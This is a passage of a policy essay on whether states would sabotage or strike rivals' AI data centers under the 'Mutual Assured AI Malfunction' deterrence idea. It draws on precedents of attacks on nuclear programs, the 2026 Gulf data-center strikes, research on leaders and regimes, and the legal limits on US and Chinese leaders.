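Less than two months after his newspaper advertisement urged Trump to win the "AI War", Alexandr Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which warns that rivals would not let any country win. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

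The argument starts from rivals' fear that a state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons nobody else could counter, and might even find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. But they could act beforehand, because frontier AI depends on scarce chips in enormous buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centers or the power plants that supply them. If all states expect this, they have little to gain by racing ahead.

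The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. But MAIM is meant to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

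Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three claims, for the case where the United States is ahead. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. The second is that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and each of the others about 60 percent, assuming the earlier ones hold, so the probability of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgment, but they show how a plausible story can still be unlikely when it depends on several uncertain steps.

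### Could anyone tell when to attack?

The most serious objection to MAIM is that governments may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centers, but these methods don't reveal better algorithms. DeepSeek's reasoning model surprised American officials in January 2025 even though they were watching Chinese AI closely. Progress might also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to report it, or take place in many laboratories at once. A rival also cannot easily tell whether spies are checking on its project or stealing from it.

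Misjudging a rival's progress in AI could be disastrous. A government might miss a real breakthrough and lose its chance to respond, or it might misread a large order of chips and attack a country that was only expanding its cloud services.

Suppose that in any given year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect this 90 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. In 1,000 such years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A leader who attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times in three. Even if the agencies cut their false alarm rate to 2 percent, about three in ten attacks would still hit a harmless project.

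The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because if several rival governments are watching the same project, a false alarm in any one of them can start an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and other ways for each side to check on the other. They also suggest that sabotage would be justified once a large fleet of AI systems is designing its own successors without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion. They argue that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. In their view, the line doesn't have to be exact. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no one has tested that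 threshold.

They are right that the problem would exist without MAIM. Still, under MAIM, leaders are supposed to use force based on this poor information. A recursion also may not have a clear beginning. AI already writes most of the leading developers' code. Somebody would have to decide how little human supervision there must be before AI research counts as fully autonomous, and American and Chinese officials might well disagree. Starting with mild sabotage helps, because answering a false alarm with a small cyberattack is a much smaller mistake than answering it with missiles.

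Other critics doubt the threat is believable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* cites an earlier critique by three RAND analysts and argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The RAND analysts also pointed out that a country that gives up its AI program to avoid sabotage has lost the program anyway, so it may as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and slows it down, and that a country that accepted the expense and delay would reveal its intentions.

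AI development might also move out of huge data centers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms and methods for training across many sites will eventually make them unnecessary. If a state had begun to hide its work, a nervous rival could then fire missiles at the wrong building and risk nuclear escalation.

The comparison with Iran supports only half of the argument, that states will use force to stop a technology they fear. But years of sanctions, sabotage and threats did not persuade Iran to give up enriching uranium, and Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

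### What a leader would have to believe

Economists and political scientists had studied preventive war long before anyone worried about AGI. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, adapt that work to the AI race. Their framework has four variables:

- how large, fast and lasting a shift in power the leader expects
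- how well an attack would work
- what the attack would cost
- whether the leader thinks conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

A rough formula shows how these variables interact. Let *D* be the loss if the rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it. Let *p* be the leader's estimate of the chance that AGI will bring such an advantage, *h* the chance that the rival would then use it, *e* the share of the danger that an attack would remove, and *C* the cost of attacking. The leader attacks when

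*p* × *h* × *e* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose *D* is 100, *C* is 15, *h* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.5. A leader who puts *p* at 0.8 expects an attack to prevent a loss of 24, which is more than *C*, and attacks. Another leader with the same attitude to risk and the same constitution, who puts *p* at 0.3, expects to prevent a loss of only 9 and does not attack.

Insulation can change the skeptic's decision. If other people bear half the losses from attacking, the leader feels a loss of only 7.5 and attacks to prevent a loss of 9. But a nuclear-armed target changes the result much more. If the loss from attacking rises to 60, even a leader who is certain that AGI will be decisive and that the rival will use it should hold back, because halving the danger prevents a loss of only 50.

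Attacking risks a war, and waiting risks domination by a rival. A cautious leader could reasonably fear either one more, so it is hard to predict which they would choose. In the other three decisions, acting is usually the bold choice, but here a leader may attack out of caution.

According to a later version of the RAND paper, quoted by Jack Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also think change will be rapid and the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as Arbel and Tokson expect, a trailing country has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that when people like him explain to officials how powerful AI may become, they could prepare them for the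 danger but could also give them a reason to attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but also leads governments to ignore the danger of losing control of AI. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as a computer program. But they think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over the missiles in Cuba, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

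Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A country that already has AGI knows that it works, and may have better weapons and defenses, which would reduce the cost term in the formula. Discussions of MAIM usually have China attacking when the United States is ahead. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the possibility of an American president attacking to protect a lead deserves at least as much attention. However, there is a precedent for restraint, since the United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly.

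American analysts have started to discuss the option in public. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, recommends that American officials rehearse a decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. If China were about to build AGI first, Stokes wrote, the government should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on data centers. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, records wide criticism of the idea as reckless. Its headline goes further than the recommendation, since Stokes asked officials only to consider strikes. But planning can itself affect a decision, as it did in 1962, when the Air Force's existing plans for Cuba shaped the options that Kennedy believed he had.

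The two sides of this debate give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would find threatening, because rivals fear a project less if they can still disable it. The RAND paper recommends spreading computing across many protected sites. In the example above, if that reduced *e* from 0.5 to 0.3, the first leader would expect to prevent a loss of 14.4, slightly less than the cost of attacking, and would no longer attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Their approach seems safer once the protection is in place, but the construction period is dangerous because a rival can see that its chance to attack is running out.

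### How states have treated nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear sites are the closest precedent, because the attackers have usually wanted to stop a rival from gaining a capability it did not yet have. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that attackers targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. The first was a failed British commando raid on a plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942. Allied bombers attacked the plant the next year, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying its products.

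Several leaders came close to attacking a rival's nuclear program but didn't do it. John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s, and the options included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, after China already had the bomb. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a raid on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute.

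Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns in every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries had very different foreign policy interests. The coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If the model is logistic, as is usual for rare yes-or-no events, past violence multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.4 to 124, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. FORRT, which catalogs attempts to check published research, reports that other researchers got the same coefficient from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but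 not a problem with the cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. The histories seem to contradict this. American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials worried that other countries would condemn them. Part of the explanation may be that the data include attacks that leaders considered and then rejected. If fear stops a leader only at the last moment, the case is still in the data, so the results can easily miss the fear's effect.

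### Different leaders, same intelligence

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the Air Force could destroy it easily, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause a severe political reaction. Israel bombed the reactor that September. The two leaders had much the same facts about the reactor, but Syria was Israel's neighbor and a much more immediate threat to Israel than to the United States.

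The political scientist Rachel Whitlark argues in *All Options on the Table* (2021) that leaders bring beliefs about nuclear weapons into office that determine whether they seriously consider a preventive attack. These beliefs concern what happens when more countries get the bomb and how a particular enemy would behave if it had one. Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about a nuclear China and kept returning to the idea of force. Lyndon Johnson inherited the same problem and many of the same advisers, but was less alarmed and let China test its bomb in 1964.

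This comparison is useful because the regime and the target stayed the same while the leader changed. It is imperfect because the drawbacks of an attack also became clearer with time, and Johnson faced an election and a growing war in Vietnam. But it supports RAND's emphasis on beliefs. If Whitlark is right, a future president's beliefs about AGI before taking office may be a better predictor of a strike on data centers than how boldly that president acts in other matters.

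Beliefs about a particular enemy may depend on its regime. In *Why Democracies Fight Dictators*, the political scientist Madison Schramm tries to explain why democracies have fought personalist dictators so often, and why the democracy has usually been the one to choose force. Schramm argues that because one person embodies such a regime, leaders in democracies tend to see a dispute with it as a personal affront and respond with anger, which makes people more willing to take risks. Schramm's cases include British and American reactions to Nasser during the Suez Crisis of 1956 and to Saddam Hussein in the Gulf War.

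Schramm treats willingness to take risks as something a particular opponent can provoke, whereas most research on leaders looks for a lasting trait. Her argument also implies that personalist rulers may be dangerous partly because of how democracies react to them. A president who saw a Chinese AGI project as Xi Jinping's personal weapon might take risks that they would not take against a project controlled by a committee. But anger is hard to distinguish from a sensible fear of rulers whom nobody can restrain, because both lead to the same policy.

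### Do personalist leaders attack more often?

The table sorts the attackers in Fuhrmann's survey by regime, which the survey itself does not do. It uses Weeks's categories where they cover the case and adds the recent attacks on Iran. It counts repeated raids on the same country's program during one war as a single campaign.

| Attacker's regime | Campaigns | Attackers and targets | Considered, but not carried out |
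|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 8 | Britain and the United States in Norway (1942–44); Israel in Iraq (1981) and Syria (2007); the United States in Iraq (1991 and 1993); the United States and Britain in Iraq (1998); Israel and the United States in Iran (2025 and 2026) | The United States against China (early 1960s) and North Korea (1994); India against Pakistan (1982–87); South Korea against North Korea (1991) |
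| Personalist | 2 | Iraq in Iran (1984–88) and Israel (1991) | Egypt against Israel (1967); Libya against Israel (1981) |
| Institutionalized autocracy | 0 | None | The Soviet Union against China (1969) and South Africa (1970s) |
| Hard to classify | 1 | Iran in Iraq (1980) | Pakistan against India (1984) |

Democracies carried out eight of the eleven campaigns, and personalist regimes carried out two. Comparing these shares with how common each type of regime is would be misleading, because most countries never have a rival with a nuclear program, or an air force of their own that could destroy one. The United States or Israel took part in all eight democratic campaigns, so the table mostly describes two well-armed countries with particular enemies.

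A fairer test compares personalist rulers only with other dictators. Personalist rulers, whom Weeks divides into bosses and strongmen, account for about 23 percent of the non-democratic country-years in her data but two of the three campaigns by non-democracies. If campaigns were spread randomly across those years, personalist rulers would account for two or more of the three about 13 percent of the time. Including attacks that dictators considered, they account for four of eight cases, and four or more would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence that personalist rulers are over-represented. Saddam Hussein ordered both of the personalist campaigns, each during a war already under way.

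Every attack on a nuclear site outside an existing war came from a democracy. Personalist rulers may be more willing to start fights in general, but they have not launched surprise raids on nuclear sites. They have much more often been the targets, which fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings and Schramm's argument.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, bombing the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) compares the campaign with Israel's two earlier ones. In Iraq and Syria, the air force had needed to destroy only one reactor in each country. Iran had spread its program across many sites and buried some of them, so Israel also killed scientists who knew how to rebuild it. Governments had killed nuclear scientists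 in secret before. An analysis from Georgia Tech found it unusual that Israel did so openly and in the same operation as attacks on buildings.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had called for action against Iran for well over a decade, so his beliefs cannot explain why the attack came in 2025. By then an attack had become less dangerous for Israel, which had badly weakened Iran's air defenses and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah the year before, and Trump was willing to help. Netanyahu had not acted without this opportunity, but an Israeli leader who feared Iran less might not have used it.

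A preventive attack can be the first of several. After the 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear sites, the United States and Israel began a much larger war on February 28, 2026, in which they struck nuclear sites again, along with Iran's missiles, armed forces and senior leaders. An attack on AI data centers might need repeating even sooner, because uranium enrichment requires unusual equipment and material, whereas a developer that lost one data center could rent another and continue from a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

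An attack can destroy its target and still make the rival try harder. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, and scholars still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or persuaded Saddam Hussein to pursue one more seriously in secret. American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991 because nobody in Washington knew they existed. AI laboratories would be easier to hide than enrichment plants if they no longer needed very large data centers.

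### Data centers in the 2026 war

On March 1, the day after the war began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes this as the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from putting out the fires. Banks and payment companies in the Gulf lost services, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

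Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf again later in the war, and its Revolutionary Guards published a list of dozens of other targets belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. American or Israeli strikes also reportedly hit a data center inside Iran that served Bank Sepah, a state bank with ties to the armed forces.

None of these attacks looks like an attempt to stop a rival's AI development. Iran was retaliating for the attack on its territory, and Fars, a news agency close to the Guards, justified the strike in Bahrain by saying that such centers supported American military and intelligence work. The Amazon buildings provided ordinary cloud computing to customers in the region. Iran had no frontier developer whose progress the United States or Israel might have wanted to delay, and a bank's computers are an economic target. Frontier developers continued their work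 without visible interruption.

It is also doubtful that a national leader chose these targets. The opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Soon afterward, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that military units were acting on general instructions they had received in advance. A commander with a list of American assets and a supply of drones could therefore have picked a data center without asking anyone. On the other side, Trump and Netanyahu decided to go to war, but leaders rarely choose individual buildings in a campaign with thousands of targets.

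The attacks did set a precedent. Military planners now have a real example of such an attack, and a government that ordered another could point to it. In *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect very large data center campuses to become high-value targets, and think new clusters of them could change how governments plan for war, especially in Asia.

### How much depends on the leader

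A surprise missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data centers would meet four of the five tests. The head of government would almost certainly give the order, the launch would happen at a clear moment, any adviser would mention the danger of nuclear war, and nobody could undo the retaliation. The strike would not meet the insulation test, because even a ruler who could stay in office after an ordinary defeat may not survive a nuclear exchange. The leader's beliefs about AGI and the enemy would matter most.

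Covert sabotage has a much weaker threshold. Intelligence agencies routinely break into foreign networks, and a team that already has access to a data center's cooling system could damage it with a few commands. A leader may approve the program once and learn the details later. Secrecy also protects the leader, because a failed operation may never become public. Since each step has little downside, leaders with quite different attitudes to risk may make the same choice. According to press accounts, George W. Bush approved the campaign that produced Stuxnet, and Barack Obama, who disagreed with him about much of foreign policy, expanded it.

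Sabotage is riskier if the target treats it as the start of a war. AI data centers also run systems for hospitals, banks and the military, so an attacker could cause far more harm than intended. The leader who approved a limited cyberattack would then have made a hugely important decision without realizing it.

Russia deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of this choice. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs might prefer preventive war if they lose hope of sabotaging or copying the front-runner's work. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, few advanced data centers to lose in retaliation and a president with little domestic opposition. Delaney also thinks Russia may have a stronger motive to attack than China, which can still hope to catch up. If one ruler's character ever decides whether a country attacks, that country could be one that is not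 competing to lead in AI.

An attack on frontier AI may be most likely in a war that begins over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Delaney adds that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish once China and the United States were fighting. Officers could then add data centers to a list of targets, as in the Gulf, and the leader's real decision would have been whether to fight over Taiwan.

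## Advisers, institutions and legal powers at the moment of choice

A leader deciding whether to bomb a rival's data centers will usually consult other people first, as Kennedy did for days before he chose the blockade of Cuba. Those people can restrain a leader beforehand, by changing the leader's mind or refusing to cooperate, or afterwards, by undoing the decision or punishing whoever made it. Both kinds of restraint take time, and there may be very little of it at a decision point. For a few days, a president who answers to a legislature and courts might therefore be almost as free as a dictator.

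### Do groups correct a leader's biases?

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) used three large experiments to test whether groups are more careful than one person deciding alone. The experiments compared individuals with groups, some made up of equals and some with a hierarchy. They covered three mental habits that tend to make people readier to use force, all of which earlier researchers had found in individuals.

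Reactive devaluation means disliking an offer because the other side made it. Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a real peace proposal by the Israeli government, and participants rated it lower when told it came from the Palestinians.

The intentionality bias is the tendency to assume that harm was deliberate. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable program without caring how it affects the environment. When the program harmed the environment, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed it intentionally, but when the program helped the environment, only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally.

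The third habit is taking risks to avoid a loss. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000, and 80 percent took the certain gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent chose the gamble, although its expected loss of 3,200 was larger than the certain loss of 3,000.

Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither type of group reduced them significantly, and groups with more varied members were about as biased as the others and slightly more prone to disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that Vladimir Putin might take more military risks because his invasion of Ukraine was going worse than he had anticipated, and that group discussion would probably not reduce that tendency.

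The tendency to gamble to avoid losses is especially relevant to AI. A leader whose advisers say that a rival is about to win the race will feel that every option is a loss, and may gamble. If the advisers instead describe the same situation as a modest lead that the country could keep, the leader may hold back. A seemingly fixed appetite for risk could therefore depend partly on how the staff wrote the briefing.

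Adding people may not help if they share a bias. Suppose five advisers each estimate the chance that a rival will attack, and each is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points in a random direction. Their average will typically be wrong by only about 4.5 points, because some of the errors cancel out. But if all five share a suspicion that raises their estimates by 10 points, averaging won't remove that error. Brad LeVeck, one of Kertzer's co-authors, and Neil Narang had argued in 2017 that democracies judge opponents more accurately because more people, with more varied views, take part. Both results can be right if groups remove random errors but keep shared ones.

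Discussion can push a group further toward what its members already think. In 1961 James Stoner, then a master's student at MIT, found that management students recommended riskier choices after a discussion than they had made alone. Psychologists later found that discussion can also make cautious groups more cautious. A president who appoints only advisers who fear China will probably come out of a meeting with them more worried about China.

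These experiments are weaker evidence about institutions than they may seem. The participants were not officials, their careers did not depend on the outcome, and the experiments could have missed a small difference. More importantly, they test whether discussion improves judgment. In Weeks's account, colleagues restrain a leader because they can remove the leader afterwards, and even a group with no better judgment than the leader's could do that.

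### Insiders who push presidents toward war

Elizabeth Saunders, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that democratic leaders are careful because of voters. Stanford FSI's *The Insiders' Game* (2024), which announces a talk on her book of the same name, describes the puzzle of why leaders sometimes wage wars that the public opposes and end wars that it still supports. Saunders argues that the main constraints on leaders come from insiders, namely presidential advisers, legislators and military officials. The Cato Institute lists Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan among the wars she examines.

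Insiders have more influence than most voters because a president needs particular things from them. A senator can block a bill that has nothing to do with the war. A general can tell Congress that the president ignored military advice, and newspapers will print it. In *Shaping National Security Decisions* (Karlin 2026), Mara Karlin, who has held senior posts at the Pentagon, praises the book's account of how the three groups shape decisions.

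Insiders can also punish a leader for holding back, as Japan's officers did in the 1930s. Lyndon Johnson worried that if he lost Vietnam, hawks in Congress would use the defeat against his domestic program, so escalation protected the program, which he cared about more than the war. Presidents with a reputation for toughness can back down at less political risk, but they also have fewer people around them who will object to starting a war. In AI policy, senators, generals and company executives could put similar pressure on a president by accusing him or her of letting China win. A cautious president might approve a megaproject, or a campaign of sabotage, mainly to keep their support.

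How much insiders can influence a leader also depends on what the leader knows. An experienced president, for example, can more easily tell when an adviser's plan rests on a weak assumption. *No Substitute for Experience* (Saunders 2017) argues that the balance of foreign policy experience between leaders and their advisers affects decisions in war. The two US wars with Iraq make a good comparison because several of the same people took part in both. Dick Cheney was defense secretary in 1991 and vice president in 2003, and Colin Powell was the top military officer in the first war and secretary of state before the second. George H. W. Bush, a former CIA director and vice president, stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait. His son, who had been a governor, invaded Iraq itself.

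The attacks of September 11, 2001, also came between the two wars, so experience cannot explain the whole difference. But few presidents or party leaders know much about AI, and if the argument about experience is right, they will depend heavily on whoever explains AI to them, who may be the head of a company that wants government money.

### Measuring personal rule as it changes

A single label for China's regime since 1976 cannot show a leader gradually gaining power. Barbara Geddes, whose questions Weeks used, therefore worked with the political scientists Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz to build an index that scores each dictatorship every year. Its eight questions are similar to Weeks's and include whether loyalists get high office and whether there are armed forces separate from the regular army.

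Geddes and colleagues use the answers to estimate personal power, which can't be observed directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Weeks simply counts the yes answers. Many dictators give good jobs to loyal people but far fewer raise a private army, so in the estimate a yes to the question about an army is stronger evidence of personal power. The yearly scores show how a ruler's power changes in office.

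The series published with their 2018 book ends in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping took over the Party, so observers have to apply the questions to him themselves. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2022 Xi began a third term as Party leader and filled the other six seats on the Party's top committee with his associates. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces. Three months later, the defense ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia.

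All of this points toward more personal rule, but some of the answers remain uncertain. Outsiders do not know whether the top committee ever talks Xi out of anything. A purge of generals could mean that Xi can remove anyone, or that he was afraid of them. If observers answered yes to three of the eight questions and could not agree about another three, Weeks's share of yes answers could be anywhere from 38 to 75 percent. A cutoff near the middle would class China as a machine at the low end of that range and as a boss at the high end.

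The same index can't be used for the United States because it describes dictatorships. The Polity project, which rates the political systems of most countries, has a broader measure that covers both dictatorships and democracies. It rates the limits on a country's chief executive from 1, for unlimited authority, to 7, for an executive whom other institutions can match or overrule. This rating feeds into an overall score from −10 to 10. Polity lowered the overall US score to 5 at the end of 2020, which is below its threshold for a democracy, and raised it to 8 in 2021. The Constitution did not change in between, so the new scores reflect judgments about how officials were behaving.

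Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, regularly asks hundreds of their colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. The rating measures democracy in general, and only partly how much power one person has.

Andrew Little and Anne Meng have criticized ratings that depend on expert judgment. Using more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, they found little evidence of the worldwide decline that the ratings showed. They suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. Other researchers replied that they found little sign of such a drift, and that a leader can weaken courts and the press long before losing an election or winning one unfairly. This debate took place before Trump's second term and concerned the whole world. It gives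 a reason to distrust small changes in the American ratings, but it does not show that the fall in 2025 was imaginary.

Even at the lowest of these ratings, the United States would not be a personalist regime in Weeks's sense. The ratings are useful here mainly as a reason not to assume that democracy always restrains leaders to the same degree.

### What a US president can order alone

A president's freedom varies a great deal between the four AI decisions and is greatest for military force. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into combat must tell Congress within 48 hours and must stop within 60 days, or 90 if the forces need time to withdraw, unless Congress approves. A missile strike on a data center would be over before the 48-hour deadline. Congress can vote to end a longer campaign, but the president can veto the measure, and overriding a veto takes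 two thirds of both houses. Trump vetoed such measures on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, and Congress failed to override him both times. Courts usually decline to hear cases about whether a war is legal.

If the CIA carries out secret sabotage, the president must approve it in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or in exceptional cases only eight senior members. The members informed can object but cannot forbid it.

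Congress has much more control over a megaproject, because a president can reorganize existing programs but cannot appropriate new money. Courts matter most when the government acts against a company, but an order can harm the company before a judge rules, as Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department showed.

A president can benefit from a legally weak order if the courts take long enough to strike it down. Suppose each week the order stays in force is worth 1 to the president, and the embarrassment of losing in court subtracts 10. If a judge strikes the order down after one week, the president ends up 9 worse off than if they had left the company alone. If the ruling takes 30 weeks, the president ends up 20 better off despite losing.

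| Decision | What a US president can do alone | What can stop a president | What can stop China's top leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a megaproject | Redirect existing programs and money | Congress, by refusing new money | Senior colleagues, if any are willing; the legislature approves what the Party proposes |
| Take control of a developer | Threaten, exclude or give orders to a company | Courts, within days or months; Congress, if the aim is ownership | Senior colleagues; no court is independent of the Party |
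| Release a dangerous model | Block some releases, but rarely force a private company to make one | Courts, if a company challenges the block | Senior colleagues; the leader can also press a company to release or hold back |
| Attack data centers | Order a strike at once | Almost nobody in time, except people who refuse the order | Almost nobody in time, except people who refuse the order |

Officials can refuse or resign, but this often only delays a president. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it, but the third official in line carried out the order the same evening. Nixon lost office the following August, partly because of the dismissal. American checks on presidents tend to work this way, helping to punish an act afterward rather than preventing it.

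The punishment became less certain in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents cannot be prosecuted for using their core constitutional powers and are presumed immune for other official acts. The Senate has never convicted an impeached president. A president in a second term cannot run again, so voters can only punish the party. In the model of a single gamble, these limits lower the share of the loss that a president feels.

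### Who can stop Xi

In practice, the bodies with formal power to restrain China's leader confirm what senior leaders have already decided. The Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, elects the general secretary, and the legislature can remove the president and decide on a declaration of war. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission. The Party's charter gives the commission's chairman overall responsibility for its work, so the other members cannot outvote him.

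Deng Xiaoping and other Party elders forced out two Chinese general secretaries in the 1980s. Hu Yaobang had to resign in 1987, and his successor, Zhao Ziyang, was removed in 1989 after opposing the use of the army against protesters in Beijing. Deng had more power than either man, although he did not hold the top office. Xi has both the office and the power, and the retired leaders who might once have been able to force him out are dead or very old.

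The Soviet Union offers a more hopeful precedent for restraint. In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues voted him out and accused him, among other things, of recklessness over Cuba. The vote came two years after the crisis, too late to stop him from sending the missiles. If a regime of this kind keeps its leader careful, it does so because the leader expects to be removed for recklessness. A leader who has replaced most of the people who could organize such a vote has less reason to expect it.

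### Do differences between regimes shrink or grow?

There is a good argument that the differences between the US and Chinese systems shrink here. A US president can order a strike or approve sabotage about as freely as Xi can, and secrecy would keep most potential critics from knowing about it. Fear of a rival affects both governments. If the experiments by Kertzer and colleagues carry over to officials, the advisers a leader does consult will share many of the leader's biases. A danger as large as nuclear war also threatens both leaders personally, so it matters less that one is easier to remove than the other.

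The opposite argument is that advisers' silence does more damage at a decision point, because the leader has almost no other way to learn that a plan is flawed. In peacetime, a bank, a newspaper or a foreign government may expose the flaw in time. Suppose each of five advisers has a 50 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw. If an adviser who notices it speaks up 80 percent of the time, there is a 92 percent chance that the leader hears about it from at least one of them. If fear of the leader lowers that rate to 10 percent, the chance falls to 23 percent.

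Leaders also fear punishment most when a decision is clearly theirs, as it would be after a failed attack. This should make accountable leaders more careful at a decision point than in routine government, but it should not affect leaders who expect to survive any outcome.

The record of militarized disputes favors the second argument, though not decisively. In each dispute somebody made a threat or gave an order, and bosses still started more disputes than other leaders did. If such moments erased the differences between regimes, that difference should not have appeared in the data. Most of the disputes were small, however, and a US president has the most legal freedom over the decision that would be most dangerous. The gap between regimes is probably widest for taking over a company, where an American court can eventually intervene, and narrowest for a surprise strike, where a president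 is restrained mainly by their own expectations about the aftermath.

### Two Moonshots

Nobody can observe a real government making these choices about AGI, so RAND has asked people to act them out. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that it has run hundreds of simulations. Rich Girven of RAND described an early batch of 52 exercises based on nine crisis scenarios, with names such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. They took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per two-hour session. Participants usually play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

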